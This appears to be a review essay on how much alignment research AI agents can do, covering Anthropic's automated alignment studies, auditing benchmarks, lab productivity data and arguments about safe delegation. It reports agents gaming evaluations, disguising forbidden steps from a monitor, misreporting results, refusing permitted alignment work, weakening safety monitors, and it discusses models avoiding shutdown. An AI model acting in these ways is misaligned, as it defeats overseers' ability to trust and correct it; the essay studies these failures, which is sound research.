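2. Write a short paper describing the method, and submit the code to a monitoring model for approval.
3. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, then share the score and the code.

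The system locked each paper before the result came in, so an agent could not change its explanation afterwards. The monitor rejected methods that copied behaviour from a stronger model or used data from the benchmarks. It also compared the code with the paper.

The evaluator ran three to five benchmarks for each fault and calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method had closed on each. It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which rewards progress on every benchmark. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80 percent of one gap and 20 percent of the other would score 40 percent, while one that closed half of each would score 50 percent. A method that made no progress on any one benchmark would score zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's performance on three tests of general ability.

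Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then tested the best methods with Petri, an automated auditing tool, in conversations of up to five turns, and the trained models behaved better in almost every case. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In another experiment, two teams of twelve agents spent a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten faults together.

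These transfer tests make the August result more convincing than the April one. They also show how much depended on the people who chose the benchmarks, because agents given only one benchmark to improve on did not find methods that generalised.

In the most ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure. That figure overstates the agent's advantage, because the early version had already received some alignment training and the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score. The production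 procedure also has to deal with far more than the ten faults covered in this test.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the paper on the study, breaks down the 39 runs (2.4 percent) in which agents cheated, all of which the researchers excluded. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewing monitor. Some runs fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it did so by repeating a method that already worked and getting a lucky score. Stealing test answers, as happened in April, would have been much harder here because the agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions.

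The paper also warns that progress could slow when failures take longer to observe. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault because each method needed only half an hour of training. If a failure appeared only after an AI system had worked for two days, five agents each testing one method at a time would need 60 days to test 150 methods.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had already written a paper on at least one of the faults, and had up to eight hours to devise a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

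Two features of the comparison favoured the agents heavily. The researchers submitted a method once, without seeing how it scored, while the agents revised theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so some of their lead was luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

The rule about general ability made having only one try a particular disadvantage for the human researchers. For three of the seven faults, every human idea either damaged the model's abilities too much or failed to improve its score. A researcher who learned this from a first attempt might have been able to fix the idea. On the other four faults, the agents needed 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea.

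The published figures for deception can also be misleading, because they compare the agents' best methods with an average that includes the researchers' worst ideas. The best method in each of several runs closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six researchers averaged 20 percent. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

The difference in cost is harder to dispute. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. If five agents worked for the full 6.4 hours it took to overtake the best human idea, they cost about $128, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips used for training, which the April study included in its figure of $22 an hour. At that rate, the five agents would still have cost only about $700.

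Human guidance did not help the agents this time. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as another 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although different starting directions had made a large difference in April.

The literature survey may explain this. It gave every agent many published human ideas to choose from, so one more may have added little. When the researchers removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap, down from 29 percent, although this was tried only once. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same published technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. The study therefore shows that agents can improve on existing research without new human suggestions, but not that they could have started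 the field themselves.

### Agents that look for hidden faults

Another line of work uses agents to find faults in models instead of fixing them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such agents, which Anthropic announced in July 2025. In trials, they uncovered hidden goals in models, built safety tests and found worrying behaviour, and Anthropic used them to help audit Claude 4. In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, which builds a set of tests for any behaviour a person names. Bloom automates part of the work of designing tests, but a person still has to decide what is worth measuring.

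Such agents are hard to evaluate because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults. *AuditBench* (2026) addresses this by planting one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 models. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked directly. An agent investigated them with different sets of tools, and did best with tools that used other AI models to write many varied prompts for the model being tested. Tools that examined the model's internal workings sometimes helped, but less.

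The agent's success depended a lot on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to catch than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and training a model more thoroughly not to confess made it harder to catch. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find than these planted ones, so the agent's success rate on *AuditBench* isn't a direct estimate of the detection rate for real models.

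Some AI agents now both test models for faults and fix them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and vulnerability to a type of jailbreak with little human intervention.

An agent also has to be willing to do the work. In the sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for example with research that would reduce a model's autonomy or that contributed directly to their own training. Open refusals are much less dangerous than sabotage because people can see them, but they would still reduce the share of work that a laboratory could delegate.

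### Agents that study a model's internal workings

The results in interpretability are weaker. Many interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to understand. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could use them to make discoveries on their own. The agents could design comparisons that ruled out false leads, but they often misinterpreted the measurements. This is a serious weakness because an agent that misreads its results can reach the wrong conclusion no matter how many experiments it runs.

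Better tools for examining a model's internals may not be enough to help agents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that giving agents the current tools has brought no clear gain. These tools include activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about internal activity in plain language. *AuditBench* similarly found that an agent learns more by questioning a model than by looking inside it.

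Success in interpretability can also be misleading. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gave an agent six problems from published studies in which people had worked out which parts of a model produce a certain behaviour. The agent designed its own experiments and repeatedly revised its explanations. Its conclusions seemed to agree with the human experts', but a closer look revealed problems with judging the agent by that agreement. Its answers could vary a lot from run to run, and there is often no established correct explanation to compare them with.

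Agents may be more useful as reviewers. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system that checks interpretability research by examining the code and data as well as the paper. It agreed with human judges more than 80 percent of the time and found 51 problems that the human reviewers had missed. A laboratory could delegate this checking even if people had done the original research, but the system's usefulness depends on how many of its disagreements with the judges were mistakes.

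### An open-ended research question

The experiments described so far gave agents a score to improve or a known answer to find. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave them neither. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors reviewed their work. One question, from a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model is working on data unlike its training data, which is not specifically an alignment problem.

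Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents' first ideas were good, and both reviewers said these ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, got disappointing results and moved on to less interesting ideas. The persona agent had planned up to 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, and it finished with almost two thirds of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers correctly identified most of the problems that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own review system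 never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again.

The engineering was much better. The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. The original authors were impressed with the agents' literature search, although the persona paper cited only 16 works, compared with 52 in the human version. The persona paper's reviewer was interested in its finding that training a model to imitate only the style of a misaligned model did not make it misbehave more broadly.

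There was no significant reward hacking either. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught the error each time.

People chose the questions and budgets, fixed a software fault, allowed an extra day and asked for clearer writing, but they gave no advice on the research itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later repeated the second question using different software and made most of the same mistakes, so the failure was not specific to Claude. GPT-5.6 Sol did find a realistic dataset, whereas the first agent had mostly worked without one.

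Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written both and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Anthropic, similarly, has an interest in showing that its models can do research. But the agents did not use their full budgets, so it is unlikely that they simply needed more time or money, and the reviewers' objections were specific.

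Claude Opus 4.8 also powered the agents that fixed the ten alignment failures. The same model therefore did very well when people supplied good benchmarks, but badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. Stronger models such as Opus 5.5 might do better at this, but their results on *TasteVal* aren't evidence of it, because every problem there had a score.

### Judging proposals and arguments

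*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement separately from the rest of research work by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher had preferred. The paper estimates that, on the 92 pairs tested, other researchers would agree with that preference 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, and none of the others did reliably better than guessing.

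The human standard is less reliable than one would think from the 77 percent figure. When the ten researchers first rated proposals on their own, they agreed only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues raised the figure by having them discuss their disagreements, then keeping only pairs where a researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. Some of what the models failed to predict may therefore have been personal preference. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Still, the models made a clear mistake in giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to.

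*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tested whether models could plan the experiments needed to support a finding. The models received the main claims of four alignment papers, with the follow-up experiments hidden. Each model could propose up to 64 experiments, and another AI judged whether any matched the hidden ones. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another. Newer and stronger models did not clearly do better than older ones.

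A low score here doesn't necessarily mean bad judgement, because there are many good ways to follow up a finding. In the hardest paper, five of the seven hidden experiments concerned one training technique, which another good researcher might not have chosen to study. One critic pointed out that four papers are too few and that the models might have done better with different instructions.

Models do better at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't easily settle. The largest compares models' ratings of arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk with experts' ratings. The other two test whether a model's beliefs are consistent and whether it can reason about decisions that involve copies of itself. Random guessing scores 0, and the researchers estimate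 the highest achievable score is about 91. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 in August 2026, and the best scores have risen steadily since late 2024.

This is the most encouraging result for delegating conceptual work, but a high score could overstate how useful a model would be. One researcher rated nearly all the arguments in the largest test, so a model could do well partly by matching her standards. The models also judged only existing arguments, and the index does not yet measure whether they can produce good ones.

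### How much of each project the agents did

None of these studies reports how many human hours the agents replaced, but the sycophancy project offers a rough way to compare them. That project takes 125 hours without AI, including 25 hours to design a test. The table counts only the steps that the agents did well.

| Experiment | Steps the agents did | Rough delegated share |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Coding, experiments, analysis | 48% |
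| Chen and colleagues | Reading, coding, experiments, analysis | 60% |
| *AuditBench* | Experiments, analysis | 20% |
| Kirgis and colleagues, persona question | Coding, experiments, possibly reading | 40–52% |

The first two figures are probably a little low. The agents in both Anthropic studies invented or adapted their own training methods, but the sycophancy project started with one, so its hours don't include that work. The figure for *AuditBench* would be higher if the agent also wrote the tests, as Bloom does.

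In the persona project, the agent attempted everything except choosing the question, which would account for 96 percent of the hours. But it analysed its results badly, drew unsupported conclusions, and wrote an unpublishable paper. At most about half of the hours were work that a researcher could have used. A laboratory that counted what its agents attempted, instead of what they did well, could almost double its estimate of the delegated share.

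The share also rises if people can reuse the same test. If ten projects shared the 25 hours of test design, each would take 102.5 hours without AI, and the share for Chen and colleagues' agents would rise from 60 to 73 percent. This saving is limited because old benchmarks become too easy for stronger models, and people have to adapt or replace them.

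## What laboratories' own measurements show

Published experiments cover a limited number of research problems, most of them prepared for the experiments. Staff at AI companies give agents real work every day, so the companies can see much more of what agents achieve. Outsiders see only what the companies publish, and nearly all of it concerns AI research in general rather than alignment research specifically.

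### OpenAI's agents at work

Until June 2026, agents across OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than the people there worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. This ratio doesn't give the share of research done by AI, because it includes time that agents spend on failed attempts and on work that nobody would have done by hand. The summary of Kahn's article in Fortune comes close to treating running time as work done when it describes agents that do three days' work for every one by a human researcher. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the scientific output. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then.

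Spending has grown even faster. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which has six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a plan takes far fewer tokens than the code that carries it out, so planning would look small even if agents did a fair amount of it.

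Work that people have stopped doing is better evidence of delegation. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions to spend the time on other improvements. Posts to a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. The delegated share is supposed to measure hours like these, which people worked before AI and no longer work, but OpenAI doesn't say how many there were.

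### Success on delegated tasks

In November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents completed a task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

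By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. If researchers assigned similar work in both months, the length of task that agents could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign.

OpenAI described its method in September and updated it for the November comparison. In the September version, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the figures are more reliable for work with a clear result, such as repairing a training script, but of little use for assessing work where success is a matter of opinion.

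None of these percentages is a share of all research, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. As a rough rule,

delegated share = fraction of hours handed over × fraction of those hours completed by AI.

Agents' success rate can fall while the share of research they complete rises. Suppose a team has research that would take 1,000 hours by hand. It gives agents 400 hours of it, in tasks of two to four hours, and they complete 46 percent unaided, which is 184 hours, or 18 percent of the research. The next month the team hands over 800 hours, including harder tasks, and the success rate drops to 35 percent. The agents now complete 280 hours, or 28 percent of the research. A cautious team could produce the opposite result by delegating only what agents already do well.

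The figures can also understate what agents contribute. If a person spends ten minutes correcting an agent during a four-hour task, the agent has not succeeded unaided, but it has saved 96 percent of the person's time. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report involved at least one intervention. Calculating the share of time saved would require OpenAI to publish how long the interventions took.

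Success also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for running and serving models. The second figure is surprisingly low, since coding is supposed to be what AI does best. Alignment researchers probably write little serving code, but their work may include other tasks that agents do just as badly, which an average would hide.

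In the report, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its computing power to keep frontier coding agents. If 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The answer about computing power implies a smaller multiplier of 1.3, using Greenblatt's exponents for labour and compute. By Amdahl's law, researchers would have to delegate at least 40 percent of their work to reach the first multiplier and 25 percent to reach the second. The choice was hypothetical, though, and some researchers may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of none, which would make the agents look less valuable than they are.

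### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Automation can also be measured by its effect on progress. On November 5, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, for which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

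The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR analysed the data in other ways, its estimates of this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

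The acceleration is also hard to see from outside the laboratories. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived and little change in pace otherwise, but that this reading is hard to defend once recent internal models are included. Mowshowitz also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

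METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably influenced the increase in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". A company can therefore speed up considerably while people still do, or at least steer, the most important work.

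Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

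An outside assessment, even with redactions, was more informative than Anthropic's public statements. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An unpublished version of Anthropic's August report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

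Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as capabilities progressing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, where the cause is plausibly the automation of research. The company wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

Anthropic also has internal data on how far AI has automated its research and development. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last parts of research will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which OpenAI's success rates for different tasks give some reason to doubt. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to the measure itself, calling the "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless because it ignores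 how AI changes which work a company takes on.

### From faster progress to a delegated share

If progress has doubled, researchers must have more than doubled their speed, and Cotra (2026) estimates roughly by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Training compute has not started growing faster, so for the overall pace of progress to double, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to two to three because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain. She then assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally in finding better algorithms. If computing power for experiments has not accelerated, researcher uplift must be the square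 of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Her rough estimate of today's uplift is about ten, close to the figure of about twelve that Anthropic staff informally report.

By Amdahl's law, a tenfold uplift requires delegating at least 90 percent of the work. Small changes early in Cotra's calculation make a large difference to the result. The table applies her squaring step to METR's central estimate and to the lower and higher figures that would not surprise METR. It attributes 80 percent of the increase to AI, uses Greenblatt's estimate that algorithms account for two thirds of progress, and omits the final adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

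| Pace of progress | Pace with AI's part only | Algorithmic speedup | Researcher uplift | Smallest share under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 46% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 79% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 11.6 | 91% |

METR is therefore uncertain enough about Anthropic's pace that AI's share of the work could be either a half or nine tenths. Amdahl's law may also overstate the share that AI must do to produce a given uplift. If researchers can replace slow thinking with quick experiments, as in the Cobb-Douglas model, AI could produce an uplift of 4.8 by doing half the work 23 times as fast as people.

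Other estimates are lower. Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 for the second quarter from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, and answers from OpenAI's researchers imply an uplift of less than two. Some of the difference may be real, since the estimates cover different companies and months. However, treating 79 percent as a measurement would be a mistake, because it depends on two disputed assumptions about computing power and on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

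### Time horizons

METR also measures AI systems directly by giving them tasks of known length. It used to estimate that their time horizons doubled every seven months. In early 2026 it added longer tasks to the test, removed flawed ones, and found much faster progress.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on that update, puts the new growth rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of companies' spending on computing power. The title of another report by METR describes the abilities that matter for AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

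If the horizon grew tenfold each year from the 14.5 hours that Africa used for March 2026, it would reach in mid-2030 the 130 working years that the AI Futures Project's model requires. That is about nine months sooner than with Africa's 129-day doubling time.

METR's time horizon of 14.5 hours in March seems to conflict with OpenAI's data, since OpenAI's agents completed only 23 percent of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided that month. Even OpenAI's October success rates would translate to a horizon of only two or three hours. The two figures may not describe the same models, and OpenAI's rates do not count a task as a success if a person stepped in. But much of the gap probably comes from the tasks themselves, because METR's leave out much of the messiness of real research. A researcher at OpenAI, for example, may hand over a task with half of its context missing. OpenAI's rates are therefore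 better evidence than METR's horizon of how much research a laboratory can delegate this year. METR's trend is more useful for judging how quickly those rates might rise.

### What people report and what trials find

Much of the evidence on uplift comes from asking people how much AI helps them, and people can get this badly wrong. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own codebases. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools than without them, but believed that AI had made them faster. They also wrote more code with AI, so a company that measured productivity by lines of code would have recorded a gain too.

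The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is no longer very informative. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most. In February, METR (2026) therefore said its new estimate was probably a lower bound on the true effect. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's judgement that the data gave "an unreliable signal". METR had made the selection worse by offering $50 an hour instead of $150, but higher pay would not solve the main problem, which is that as AI improves, the developers who gain most from it will be the hardest to recruit for a trial that requires working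 without it.

Because controlled trials are so difficult, METR has also used surveys. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents' median estimate of the change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, while their median estimate for speed was 3 times. METR expects the change in speed to overstate the change in value. It also gives reasons to doubt the size of the estimates, including that its own staff gave the lowest ones.

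Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The developers in METR's trial, who used tools from about that time, worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. If the two groups had been alike, the survey would have overstated the gain by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce the twofold gain that respondents reported for March 2026 to about 1.3. This correction is crude because the people and the work were different, and nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size as the tools have improved.

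Companies also use staff surveys as evidence about risk. In February, Anthropic used a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 as part of its argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the model automating research. In a review published in May, METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the questions were framed badly and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

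METR also made the broader criticism that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Asking staff whether a model can replace a researcher does not show whether it already does half of the researcher's work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration among the non-public evidence on which Anthropic's report also relied.

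Anthropic's staff later reported that Mythos had made them four times as productive. Redwood Research doubted the number and asked the company to define it precisely and to say what its leaders believed the true speedup was. It suggested that an outside party survey or interview employees instead. METR conducted such interviews in the autumn, but drew its main public estimate from benchmark scores. The informal reports of a twelvefold uplift have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys. Their agreement with Cotra's tenfold estimate is some support for both, but her estimate is so uncertain that a fourfold uplift would also have been compatible with it.

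### What carries over to alignment

No laboratory appears to have published a measure of how much AI helps its alignment researchers or how often it succeeds at their tasks. OpenAI's November report comes closest. It classified contributions by research area and counted them in workweeks. Contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any area. OpenAI attributes this to new staff, people moving into safety work, and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents were involved in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The count roughly indicates where researchers directed their effort, and it would rise in the same way even if none of them used AI.

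METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would not have measured how much alignment research was delegated to AI systems, but it could have shown whether alignment researchers had enough computing power to use large numbers of agents.

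General figures are therefore the best available guide, and probably a good one for part of the work. An alignment researcher who trains a model to be less sycophantic uses much the same code, chips and agents as a colleague who trains it to be better at mathematics. Both need someone to watch the training run and lose days when the infrastructure breaks. If agents have reduced the need for office hours in capabilities research, they should save alignment researchers similar time. Some alignment work may gain even more because it needs less compute. A labour uplift of 4.8 would make progress 2.2 times as fast if labour and compute mattered equally, but 4.1 times as fast if a team's output were proportional to labour^0.9 × compute^0.1.

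The figures apply much less well to work with unclear goals. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from its September success rates. If an agent proposes a definition of deception and nobody can say whether it is a good one, the attempt would probably count as neither a success nor a failure. A safety team could therefore record the same success rate as a capabilities team but be able to delegate much less of its work, because the rate would exclude more of that work.

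The sycophancy project takes 125 hours by hand if the researcher has to design a test, and 60 of those hours go to coding, experiments and analysis. If she divided the 60 hours into tasks of two to four hours and agents completed 46 percent of them unaided, the agents would do about 28 hours of work, or 22 percent of the project. If she quickly corrected the agents whenever they went wrong on the rest, their share could approach 48 percent, which is the limit however often they succeed at these kinds of task. To do 90 percent of the project, agents would also have to do most of the reading, writing and test design, and nobody has published how often they succeed at those in a working alignment team.

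Safety work can also go wrong in a way that success rates do not measure. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. When an agent breaks a training script, the failure is usually visible and someone fixes it. But when an agent weakens a monitor, the first sign may be fewer alarms, which looks the same as an improvement in the models' behaviour.

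## Whether AI becomes useful enough before it becomes dangerous

Some researchers think that any AI able to solve the hard parts of alignment would already be dangerous. If they are right, a laboratory could safely delegate plenty of coding and testing, but not the hardest problems. Others expect a period, perhaps a short one, when AI can do nearly all of the research and people can still control it.

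### The argument that usefulness and danger arrive together

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a leading defender of the first view. McKenzie summarised his argument in 2022, although Soares did not review the summary. It has three premises:

1. Solving alignment requires an understanding of how to control minds, which takes a higher grade of thinking than most engineering does.
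2. An AI with that understanding can also do many dangerous things, just as an AI that can drive a blue car can drive a red one.
3. Working solutions to alignment are a tiny part of everything such an AI could produce, and directing a dangerous AI reliably towards so small a target is the original alignment problem.

If all three are true, people have to solve alignment before they can safely ask an AI to solve it. But this applies only to the hard part of the research, so it limits the value of what people can delegate more than the share they can delegate.

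Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky have since argued that a human-level AI could not solve alignment either. In their view, people would need an AI more capable than humanity's geniuses, and could not trust it until they had solved alignment. One critic replied that researchers need only agents they can trust with long tasks, not a genius. The two sides disagree about whether alignment needs a major breakthrough or a large amount of competent work.

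John Wentworth frames the question in terms of optimisation pressure, or how hard a search pushes towards an unlikely result. If people already have a 50 percent chance of solving alignment in time, AI has to add only one bit of optimisation, which doubles the chance to 100 percent. If their chance is one in a million, AI has to add about 20 bits. Wentworth thought that more pressure made subtle failures more likely, and that the field was too confused to know how much pressure it needed. He therefore wanted people to do more of the research themselves, because they can examine their own reasoning and each advance leaves less for AI to do.

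He did think one objective was safe in theory: running a very fast simulation of alignment researchers in a stable environment. Language models are a poor way to do this. A model asked for an essay that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano will publish in 2040 might predict, perhaps correctly, that a misaligned AI will be in control by then and will fake the essay.

### A model that imitates a researcher

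Soares explained his reasoning in more detail to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes an imaginary training process that they used to find where they disagreed. A model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 learns to predict text until it has the raw ability to replace top alignment researchers. Its developers then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like one researcher, Alice. Karnofsky chose this design because it seemed unusually safe. Both agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be as safe as she is.

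Soares expected the model to become dangerous anyway. At first it would learn shallow patterns, such as Alice moving on to another neuron when she finishes examining one. Eventually Alice has examined them all and must work out how they fit together, and nothing in the training text shows what she does next. To predict her, the model would need the habits that make her effective, such as keeping the larger aim in mind, gaining general knowledge and removing obstacles. Without these habits it would drift, perhaps examining the first neuron again. The same habits help with almost any goal, and they lead naturally to gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, which the field calls convergent instrumental subgoals.

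Soares thought Alice's decency would be much harder to learn. Alice doesn't murder people for their money, but a sensible person in her position who secretly wanted to conquer the world wouldn't either, so a model could predict the text without learning her real reasons. A model can also learn from its failures to gain influence, but nothing similar corrects its mistakes about what Alice values, so those mistakes would tend to last.

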